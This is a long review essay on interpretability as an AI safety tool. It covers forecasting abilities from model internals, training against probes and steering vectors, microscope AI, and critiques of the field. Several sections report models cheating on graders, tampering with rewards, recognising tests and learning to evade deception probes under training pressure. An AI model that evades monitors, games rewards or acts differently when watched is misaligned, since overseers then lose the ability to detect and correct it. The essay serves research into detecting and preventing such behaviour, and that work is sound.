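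Changes in $\lambda$ have matched known events in the training of small transformers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) recounts five stages that an earlier study found this way. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Previous-token heads begin to form next, followed by induction heads. The earlier study could not determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage. The method can detect a change nobody was looking for, but it may not show what the change is, which a safety team would mostly want to know.

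Timaeus, a research organisation that works on this programme, reported in its review of 2024 that it had scaled the main techniques to models with billions of weights, which removed its main worries about whether they were practical. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. It reports that at this scale the usual way of estimating $\lambda$ can move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. The estimate then no longer describes the close neighbourhood of the trained model.

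Ji and colleagues used a more careful method on Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion weights and 154 saved versions from its training. They first intervened on the model's components to identify the circuit it uses to match brackets, then checked whether the geometry changed when a component became more important. It did to some extent (the median correlation was 0.51), but most of this reflected a trend across the whole model, so the geometry was a poor guide to which component was changing. Pythia-1B also learned bracket matching gradually and never very well, so the experiment could not test whether geometry can be used to predict a sudden jump. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet used $\lambda$ to predict such a transition before it happened.

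### The record on frontier models

There seems to be no published case of researchers correctly predicting a new ability from a frontier model's internals. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early warning from internals is retrospective. The nearest successes concern fine-tuning. Internal features linked to emergent misalignment have sometimes revealed it before behavioural tests did, and activations measured before fine-tuning have predicted how aligned a model would be afterwards. These forecasts are useful, but they cover a model's behaviour after a small amount of further training, not the abilities of a much more capable model.

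Forecasts made without looking inside the model have a better record than interpretability. Researchers can predict a model's overall loss before they train it. They can also predict some abilities that appear suddenly. Fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and by measuring how this effect depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, researchers have predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Others have estimated how often a model will do something rare and harmful, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis, from a sample of queries up to a thousand times smaller than the number expected in use.

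None of these methods requires understanding a circuit, but they do require a test for the ability and usually some sign of it in smaller models. Extrapolation would fail if a model gained a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for, or that weaker models didn't show even after fine-tuning. Researchers might still be able to predict such an ability from a model's internals. That possibility is a reason to do interpretability research, but the research has not yet achieved this.

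### Testing theories of danger

The third claim doesn't require predicting a date. Theories of how AI becomes dangerous often imply something about a model's internals, so researchers can look for it in current models. Deceptive alignment, for example, requires a model to recognise tests and behave differently because of them. Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supported this part of the theory, but not the part about hidden goals.

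Such evidence can confirm a theory much more easily than it can refute one. Finding nothing proves as little as it does in verification, and someone who expects models to scheme could also argue that present ones aren't capable enough.

Researchers have also already done much of this forecasting with behavioural experiments. They discovered emergent misalignment by asking fine-tuned models ordinary questions, and later explained it with internal features. In other experiments, researchers trained models to exploit simple flaws in their rewards and found that this could lead to worse misconduct, including tampering with the reward itself. These results gave people reason to change their expectations of later systems, whether or not anyone could explain the mechanism.

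### What a successful forecast would look like

Suppose a developer learns from small models that some hacking skill depends on a particular circuit, and that another component always forms before it. A third of the way through training a frontier model, the developer finds that component. It gives an outside auditor a sealed prediction of the score the model will reach on a named test and when. It also records forecasts based on the loss curve and on extrapolation from smaller models. If the model reaches the predicted score at the predicted time and the other methods missed it, interpretability would have its first clear success at forecasting.

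One success wouldn't be enough to trust the method. Even a forecaster whose intervals were right only 60% of the time would get five out of five about 8% of the time. The developer would also need to know how often the method predicts a skill that never appears. Howe could measure this by training dozens of small models that were unable to learn the skill, but a frontier developer usually has a single run and no such models to compare it with. It could partly compensate by forecasting many abilities in the same run and testing for false alarms on smaller models. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows what precedes most of the abilities people worry about.

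The forecast also has to come early enough to be useful. If Howe's proportion held for a frontier model, which nobody has shown, an ability that would appear on day 60 of training would trigger the warning around day 51. Nine days is long enough to pause the run and test the model, but probably not to agree on new rules with a regulator or a rival company.

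## Shaping training, and learning from a model instead of deploying it as an agent

A good forecast would give developers time to prepare for a model. Some researchers would rather use interpretability to change the model, by rewarding it for reasoning well or by keeping it from learning a bad trait. A more radical proposal, microscope AI, is to study what a trained model has learned without ever deploying it as an agent.

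### Feedback on process

Training usually rewards a model for its answers, so two lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is better. Raters also can't correct a fault that rarely shows up in the answers they rate. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah proposes giving feedback on the process too, and compares this to asking students to show their work, which lets a teacher correct a bad method that happened to give the right answer.

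In the simplest version, a probe gives each answer a dishonesty score $s$ between 0 and 1. If the answer itself earns $r$, developers could train the model on

$$R = r - \beta s$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the process matters. With $\beta = 0.5$, a correct answer worth 1 earns 0.95 if its score is 0.1, but only 0.6 if its score is 0.8. The model gradually shifts towards answers with low scores.

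Olah and his coauthors themselves warned that a model can score low without being honest. Developers who train a model on what an interpretability tool shows are training it to look right in the tool, and it may end up fooling them.

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* gives two answers to this worry. The ambitious one is a tool so good that a model can't be trained to fool it. The modest one is a tool that is hard to fool, so that training tends to produce honest reasoning instead. Some members of Nanda's discussion group added that training would have to produce a crude deceiver before a sophisticated one. A tool that catches only crude deception might then be enough to steer training away from both. Nanda himself expected the tool to break under the pressure of training.

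### Removing a direction during training

Two newer methods change a model's activations during fine-tuning, instead of scoring them, to try to control what the model learns from its data. For instance, a model trained on examples of insecure code could learn only to write insecure code, or it could learn to be malicious in general, which a developer would much rather avoid.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the broad lesson. Researchers first look for directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. They can take these from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They then fine-tune the model while deleting whatever part of its activations lies along those directions. If the directions $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1,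 the model continues its computation with

$$h' = h - \sum_i (h \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and the only unwanted direction is $(1, 0)$, the model continues with $(0, 4)$. The researchers apply the same deletion to the gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes, so strengthening the concept does not reduce the training loss. After fine-tuning, they stop deleting the direction and use the model normally.

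Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that CAFT reduced the rate of emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-weight model. However, somebody has to find and interpret the directions for each model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that nobody has tested whether CAFT works across a wide range of model families and sizes.

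Preventing a model from learning anything would also prevent emergent misalignment, so Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used training data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one of their nine setups, the data gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn the French but not the broad misalignment. On average, CAFT had a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering. The results varied a lot between setups and the error bars were wide, so this doesn't settle which method is better.

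### Supplying the direction instead

In preventative steering, researchers try to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait by pushing it towards that trait during training. They use a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that they pick the layer of the network where steering has the strongest effect. They add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The idea is that the model already shows the trait while it trains, so it can fit the data without building the trait into its weights.

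As a toy example of why the amount matters, suppose that fitting the data requires a sycophancy level of 10 and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning raises it by 8. If the vector supplies all 8 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the model is back at 2 once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies only 5, training changes the weights to make up the other 3, and the model ends up at 5.

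In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that steering only partly suppressed the traits it targeted. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, fine-tuning raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table gives the scores with the strongest steering they tried, and a side effect that appeared when they attacked the models with harmful requests.

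| Model | Sycophancy, steered | Hallucination, steered | Successful attacks after hallucination training, unsteered and steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% and 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% and 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% and 6.3% |

The hallucination vector had a much bigger effect on whether models refused harmful requests than on hallucination. This may be because the fine-tuning data had badly weakened refusals and the steering mostly prevented that damage. Steering against sycophancy changed refusals less, and sometimes made them worse. The larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test but improved slightly on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely moved throughout, so a developer who checked only those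 scores would have missed even the large changes.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that interventions of this kind also make a model worse at learning the narrow behaviour in its data. This hardly matters when the behaviour is bad medical advice, but it would be a serious problem if the behaviour were a skill the developer wanted.

A developer can also make a model worse by steering it in the wrong direction during training. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misaligned persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in three separate runs, while steering in random directions caused no increase. They attribute the rise to how obviously harmful the data were. They think removing the persona helps when the persona is a shortcut to a less obviously harmful task, such as writing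 insecure code, and backfires when it is one part of a broader solution. The toy example suggests a simpler explanation. If steering subtracts 8 from the model's level during training, the weights have to add 16 to reach 10, and the model ends up at 18 when the steering stops.

### Why strong pressure should defeat both methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is enthusiastic about both methods but says that enough pressure from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, will break them. If a model can do well in training only by getting around the intervention, every training step pushes it toward doing so.

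The team hopes to use them where the model can fit the training data without learning the unwanted behaviour. Nanda, who leads the team and is a coauthor of the CAFT paper, explains why in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Gradient descent tends to learn whichever solution is easiest. With insecure code, the narrow lesson fits the data too, so the intervention only has to make the broad lesson harder to learn than the narrow one, which is much easier than making it impossible to learn. Success against emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence about cases where the bad behaviour itself earns the reward, such as cheating on a task that the model can't do honestly.

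### Whether trained-on tools lose their value for audits

Many people in AI safety think developers should never train on interpretability tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes thoughts better and partly makes bad thoughts harder to detect. In 2025, Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique." He argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on how the model produced them, because they need to be able to inspect that process when something goes wrong.

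The dispute intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire published "Intentionally Designing the Future of AI", an essay by its co-founder Thomas McGrath. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) objected that the approach described looked like the forbidden technique. It also noted that Goodfire seemed to be splitting each training update into meaningful parts and choosing which to apply, instead of penalising bad thoughts, but left open whether this difference was enough to avoid the problem.

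The best argument against training on a model's internals is that developers need to keep something to check the model with. If they train on its answers, they can still look for trouble in its chain of thought. If they train on the chain of thought as well, they can still look at the activations. If they then train on the activations and the detector stops flagging problems, either the model has improved or the detector has stopped working, and they have nothing left to check to find out which. A critic who made this argument under Nanda's post also predicted that companies would use any technique that seemed to stop models from cheating, unless somebody had already proved that it hid the cheating.

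Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody has shown internals to be uniquely dangerous to train on. He thinks they may be the best place to specify some of the things developers care about most, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He also doubts that training on internals would sacrifice much yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. If training ruins one kind of probe, a different kind may still work. He worries more about retraining the probe throughout the training run, which he expects would eventually make the model hard to probe at all.

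A commenter on Nanda's post disputed that such methods would be hard to add to a frontier company's training systems, and said that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days. This seems plausible for a probe but less so for CAFT, which has to alter the model's computation during training.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between the two in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but thinks that human brains do something similar without disaster. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some innate reward must depend on what they believe. He thinks this mostly works because the reward changes what people want without directly rewriting what they believe. An AI system built with the same separation might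 be safer to train with interpretability in the loop. Language models lack this separation, and Byrnes concedes that even a system with it could drift indirectly towards undetected deception.

### What the experiments found

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews the experiments and finds that a lot depends on how the probe enters training. A developer can let the gradient pass through the probe, which tells every weight how to change in order to lower the score. Reinforcement learning usually works differently. In its simplest form, the update for a response $y$ is proportional to

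$$R\;\nabla \log p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's probability of producing the response and $\nabla$ gives the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. The probe affects only the number $R$. A bad score makes the response less likely in future, but nothing in the formula tells the model to write the same response with different activations. Taufeeque and colleagues proved this in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. They also found that with strong enough penalties, for the probe's score and for drifting away from the original model, training produced honest programs that passed as many tests as those of models with no incentive to cheat.

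Goodfire's experiment used probes to reduce hallucination. Some probes flagged doubtful claims, the model could then retract or correct them, and other probes graded its corrections. The resulting system hallucinated 58% less often. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. The probes still worked on the trained model.

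In another experiment, a model solving programming problems could cheat because it had access to the function that graded it. Training with a penalty based on a probe's output stopped the cheating in every run, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time. But the model showed signs of evading the probe in a minority of those runs, and models clearly learned to evade probes in a separate study that rewarded the behaviour the probes detected.

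These results fit Nanda's path of least resistance. Honesty is easy here because a model can avoid hallucinating by admitting that it doesn't know something. The critics' prediction looks much more plausible where no honest response earns much reward.

Keeping a detector out of training does not guarantee that it will still work afterwards, which is a problem for both sides. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models in a setting where the best strategy was to write the expected answer straight into the code. The rate at which general deception probes scored a deceptive response above an honest one fell from about 99% to between 38% and 66%, even though no probe was used in training. Guessing would give 50%. A new probe trained on examples from the task separated deceptive from honest responses perfectly, but training one requires knowing which responses are deceptive. Here, researchers can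 tell by reading the code, but they have no comparable way to label a hidden goal.

The evidence therefore supports more research, and perhaps cautious use against faults that developers can check independently, but it doesn't support training against a scheming detector and then relying on that detector, or a closely related one, to declare the model safe. The review recommends holding back some measures unrelated to those used in training. That's sensible, but the review acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how closely the different measures are related.

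### Microscope AI

Process feedback still produces a model that developers will probably deploy. With microscope AI, people would instead study a predictive model and use what they learn from it. Olah contrasts Google Translate with an imaginary interface to everything Google Translate has implicitly learned about language. That interface could teach its users some linguistics instead of just giving them translations.

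The safety argument is that a model has far fewer ways to do harm if people don't let it act, whatever goals it has learned. People would still have to interpret the model correctly, because a convincing but false account of what it has learned could lead them to do something harmful.

The best-known real case comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions that represented ideas behind its moves. They kept only ideas that seemed to be missing from human play and that they could teach to another network. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on new positions afterward.

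The result is impressive because grandmasters have little left to learn from ordinary chess teaching, but four players is a small sample. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved about 6% of the time. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would show how much of the benefit came from the extracted ideas. The researchers also taught the ideas by example and did not have to put them into words. Examples alone might not be enough for knowledge that people need to combine with what they already know about medicine or engineering.

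Goodfire has used interpretability to look for a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Work like this is a good test of whether researchers can learn from a model by interpreting it, because they can check a proposed biomarker against patient data without trusting the model or their interpretation of it.

Neither example shows that microscopes could replace agents. The grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero, but it would still beat all of them, so anyone who mainly wanted to win would let it choose the moves. Olah concedes that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents for this sort of reason, and in 2019 he had only some hope that much better tools, or a field less focused on building agents, might change that. He also expected models' concepts to become alien to people once models passed human level, which is where a microscope would have the most to teach. Companies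 have since deployed agents widely. Microscope AI may still be a good way to do science, but it reduces the danger from agents only to the extent that it leads people not to build them.

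## The case that interpretability is the wrong priority

Microscope AI might be good science and still do little to reduce the danger from agents. Some critics similarly think that interpretability as a whole would not make AI safe even if it worked. Others think that researchers could reach its goals more directly, that nobody could understand an explanation of such a large system, or that the research helps companies build more capable AI.

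### Whether every goal has a more direct route

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the broadest case in August 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He went through Nanda's list of justifications and, for many of them, named an alternative he thought would work better. He argued that companies need governance work to trust each other, and he thought a public statement on AI risk had already done more for coordination than interpretability probably ever would. He also argued that rules for releasing models could rely on tests for dangerous capabilities. He cited an expert survey of 50 recommended practices for AI developers, none of which mentioned interpretability. Even learning from a model may not require studying its internals, since Go players pick up new strategies by watching programs play.

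Segerie also doubts that a long list of justifications makes interpretability a good priority. Someone who cares about one goal would usually do better with a project designed for it than with one that serves many goals a little.

He writes that perhaps his main problem with interpretability is that it reinforces the idea that people must build powerful, dangerous AI and then align it. He also thinks too many newcomers choose the field. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as the same organiser's other hackathons.

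Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is the wrong way to judge new science. In a reply under the post, he points out that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He thinks people in AI safety reason too much backwards from the outcome they want, and too little forwards from research that gives useful feedback. Interpretability clearly seems to him the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and he considers that reason enough to do it. Segerie would prefer AI that is safe by design, but Ngo answers that designing for safety requires knowing what happens inside the network.

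Ngo's examples are both sciences that succeeded, and people choosing between young fields can't know which ones will. His point about feedback is more helpful, because researchers can test an explanation of a circuit by intervening on the circuit. That is a good reason for the field to exist, but it doesn't settle how big it should be. Ngo and Segerie disagree less about size than they seem to. Ngo agrees that junior researchers probably put too much weight on interpretability, and Segerie thinks some people should work on it.

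The field also looks large or small depending on the comparison. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. (The article is on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.) Segerie's argument applies fully to a new interpretability researcher who would otherwise have been designing tests for regulators, but hardly at all to one who would otherwise have been building larger models.

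A commenter on the post objects that he mostly asserts the value of his own alternatives rather than arguing for it, and that much research on coordination helps people act now without helping them work out how to do better later.

Around January 2025, Segerie reviewed his own claims. He still considered the main one basically right, though he was unsure. He could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical goal outside toy problems, but he conceded that he had undervalued the indirect benefits of understanding models. Anthropic's later steering tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a better candidate for such a success than anything available to him at the time.

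Some of the field's defenders would also put other methods first for now. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas but says he can't point to a success story for it in AI safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. This seems sensible, provided the investment starts well before then.

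Segerie's post cites Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2019), a philosophy paper that reaches a similar conclusion. Krishnan argues that people can often achieve the goals of interpretability by other means. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its lending model treats women worse than men. It could study the network, or it could change the sex on several thousand applications, leave everything else alone, and count how many decisions change. The second method tests for direct discrimination without anyone having to explain the model.

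This works because the bank is asking what the model does. A developer worried about deceptive alignment wants to know why a model behaves well, and an aligned model and a deceptive one may behave the same on every test. Krishnan's objection is much weaker in that case, although the developer could still try to avoid the question by containing the model.

### Whether anyone could grasp the explanation

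*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to use, and that these goals are incompatible. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. The paper suggests that if such an explanation existed, developers could probably have built a far smaller model instead.

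A kilobyte-long explanation of a terabyte-sized model would leave out a great deal. There are about $2^{8{,}000}$ possible texts a kilobyte long, but $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ possible files of a terabyte. If every file had such an explanation, an enormous number of different models would have to share the same one, and they could differ in anything it didn't mention. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect explanations to leave out the edge cases, which are unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer and which often carry the risks.

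Critics also think the field's record supports them. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of its layers to random values. In BERT, a language model, the sentences that most activated one neuron followed a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers switched to another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding components of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed responsible for one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

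The counting argument includes every possible file, most of which no training run would ever produce. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* makes a similar point about the even more pessimistic argument that cryptography allows a network to hide deceptive behaviour so well that nobody could find it. The essay accepts that such networks are possible but argues that training produces a special class of networks that are easier to analyse. Similarly, no general method can prove what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers have verified real code, including versions of the Linux kernel.

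An explanation also doesn't need to cover everything. The essay concedes that understanding a whole model down to its neurons is neither likely nor desirable, and relies instead on separation of scales. An engineer can tell whether a bridge will stand from loads and strains, without following the crystals in the steel. If networks are organised similarly, perhaps only a handful of high-level behaviours are active each time a model produces a word or word fragment. Deception is a high-level behaviour, so checking for it every time might take little compute. The author calls this a plausible story and gives no such story more than a 50% chance. A plausible story is enough to answer a claim that interpretability can't work, but a developer couldn't rely on it.

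Hendrycks and Hiscott use much the same comparison to argue the other side, pointing out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules. They want researchers to start from the high level, with representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Probes and steering vectors work similarly. So the complexity argument applies to only one branch of interpretability, the study of small components. The remaining dispute is whether that branch will ever lead researchers to the right high-level concepts.

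People may not understand those concepts even if researchers find them. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argues that an AI's thoughts are built from utterly alien concepts. Potts is more hopeful, because people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them, whereas biologists make progress on systems they didn't build and can't fully observe. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, think biologists understand cells much better than interpretability researchers understand AI, despite having worse access, which suggests that access isn't the main difficulty. But biology is also a much older and better-funded field, as they admit, so the comparison doesn't show how far interpretability could get with similar time and funding.

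### What to do after finding a dangerous thought

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that discovering that a model is planning something terrible would not tell researchers how to build a more capable model that has no such plan. Even if DeepMind refused to run its dangerous system, he argues, Facebook might destroy the world with another one two years later.

He and Soares explain why repair would be hard in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*. They expect an advanced AI to want different things from its operators, so working against them really would get it more of what it wants. The abilities that let it notice useful opportunities elsewhere would let it notice this one too, so engineers couldn't remove the dangerous thought as if it were an isolated fault. Retraining the model until the alarm stopped might only teach it to hide the thought.

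*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* gives the *Titan* submersible as an example of a useless alarm. Its owner, OceanGate, had fitted sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and *Titan* made several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

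Yudkowsky and Soares blame the lack of a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, which would have let OceanGate interpret the reading. But better theory might not have helped, because OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations after he warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring wasn't enough.

Finding the cause of a problem sometimes leads to a fix, and Yudkowsky describes one such case. Transluce, an independent research lab, asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it answered 9.11. Some of the most active parts of the network usually respond to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When Transluce suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

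Yudkowsky applauded this, though he noted that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. It was also easier to fix than a model's goals would be. Everybody knew the correct answer, and the model could already produce it once the distraction was gone, whereas suppressing a bad goal doesn't give a model a good one.

However, people can leave a dangerous model switched off without knowing how to repair it. Olah's proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* was to discard it and train another. This helps much more if training often produces a safe model. Suppose a detector misses 10% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, and each attempt at training is independent. If half of all newly trained models are dangerous, then by the earlier formula for a search that finds nothing, the first model to pass has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, down from 50%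 without the detector. If 99% are dangerous, the chance is still about 91%, and the developer will on average have discarded about eight models first. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI to fool its monitors is far easier than training it to want what people want, which puts their view much closer to the 99% case.

Evidence of danger could also persuade people to stop building such models, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. They doubt that everyone would stop when warned of danger. A company sometimes will, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused training and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was responding to visible misbehaviour and its rivals were free to carry on. Segerie would say that this is why coordination matters more than understanding the models, since nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though people understand how they work.

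The argument that interpretability is insufficient is strong against anyone who hopes that interpretability alone will make AI safe, but it gives little reason not to fund the research. Yudkowsky and Soares say they once told a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to. They would give the same advice today, they say, even though they guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

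### Whether the research speeds up AI

People who understand a network can use that knowledge to make it more capable. Segerie argued in 2023 that using it to improve capability would be easier than using it for oversight, because developers have clear measures of capability and no comparable measure of safety. A commenter on a post by Soares added that trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

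Model designers have already used some interpretability findings to build better models. Induction heads let a transformer find an earlier passage and copy what came next, but a transformer has to look back over all the text so far, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. State space models need less computation because they carry forward a summary of fixed size, but this makes it harder for them to recall an exact earlier passage. Induction heads gave designers a specific ability to aim for, and Potts says the discovery led to better state space models, including H3 and BASED. He also cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a way to see what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a better classifier than any before it.

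Segerie's other example is weaker. He says the practical use of the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer partway through its layers, has been to make models faster. The paper he has in mind used a very similar method but did not cite the logit lens, so its method may have been developed independently.

Interpretability could also increase demand for AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, which makes it hard to use opaque models for them.

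In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supports the research but wants insights that could significantly advance AI shared only within a network of people who have promised not to use them that way. He thought the field was not close to such insights at the time, but he expected that if it became good enough to matter for safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first.

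A reply to Soares argues that secrecy would do more harm than he thinks, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The writer would accept AI being six months further along in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily. In 2019, Olah similarly accepted faster progress because he expected the gain in safety to outweigh it.

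Segerie has since withdrawn most of this charge. By early 2025 he thought that useful sparse autoencoders probably wouldn't advance capabilities much, and that interpretability seemed better at deleting abilities than adding them. He also doubted that the new architectures would matter much, given Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the claim that scaling up simple methods beats designs based on human insight. But he still would not be very surprised if interpretability led to a completely new kind of AI that learned from much less data.

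Potts cites the same architectures as evidence that interpretability leads to real improvements. These architectures also make it harder to argue that the research is both useless and dangerous. A critic who argues both has to show, as Segerie tried to, that the results help capabilities more than safety.

Exaggerated claims about interpretability can do harm even if the research produces no breakthrough. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president and the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later admitted that it was. Politicians who believed the claim would have had less reason to regulate AI.

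### Which justifications the arguments reach

The arguments about opportunity cost and harm apply to every justification, because any researcher could work on something else and anyone can use a published result for another purpose. The other two arguments depend much more on what the research is for.

| Argument | Strongest against | Weakest against |
|---|---|---|
| Another method reaches the goal more directly | Forecasting, and coordination between companies | Detecting deception that leaves no trace in behaviour |
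| Nobody could grasp the explanation | Verification | Shaping training, where a tool may work without a human explanation |
| Finding a dangerous thought doesn't remove it | Detecting deception, and verification | Learning from a model that nobody deploys as an agent |
| The research speeds up AI | Debugging, and designing models deliberately | Forecasts that say when an ability will appear but not how to produce it |

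The complexity argument mostly doesn't apply to debugging, because someone who wants to know why a model got 9.11 wrong can ignore nearly everything else in the network. The insufficiency argument applies to debugging only when the investigator finds a cause that nobody can change. Using interpretability to shape training is meant to provide what Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing, a way to produce a model with better goals. But they also object that training against a detector teaches a model to fool it.

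Keeping interpretability methods secret to reduce harm would suit some justifications for the research better than others. A company can debug its own models with unpublished tools, but regulators and rivals would have much less reason to accept a safety claim based on a method they could not examine.

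## How complete an understanding is needed, and whether it can be had

If the complexity argument is right and nobody can reach a near-complete understanding of a model, the strongest form of verification is impossible. Debugging would still be possible, as would detection that only has to work some of the time.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and now worked on specific safety problems. One reason was that models now sometimes cheat on tasks or recognise when they are being tested, so researchers can study problems that used to be hypothetical. The other was that ambitious interpretability work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress.

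The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active directions. It succeeded, but nobody knew how much a smaller error helped, or how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more by testing SAEs on a practical task. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable directions to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but the classifier mostly did not. SAEs were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal of whether a model knows anything about a named person.

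The team therefore recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. For example, an auditing game with a present model can stand in for finding hidden goals in future systems. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would make you believe you had got closer to the real goal.

A proxy task can also test an explanation. Researchers supervised by members of the team compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could also backtrack fairly well if someone wrote "Wait" for it, so training may have mostly taught the model when to backtrack. To check, the researchers let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This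 hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers learned something real about what the training did without tracing a circuit.

### Whether partial understanding was enough

Google DeepMind says interpretability's practical successes all came from very incomplete understanding. Its main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked even though the researchers knew little about how the model recognised tests.

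The team's rough explanation for why this works is that a network has some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the legible structure but very little on the tail. The team is content to ignore the tail, or to put a limit on how much it can matter.

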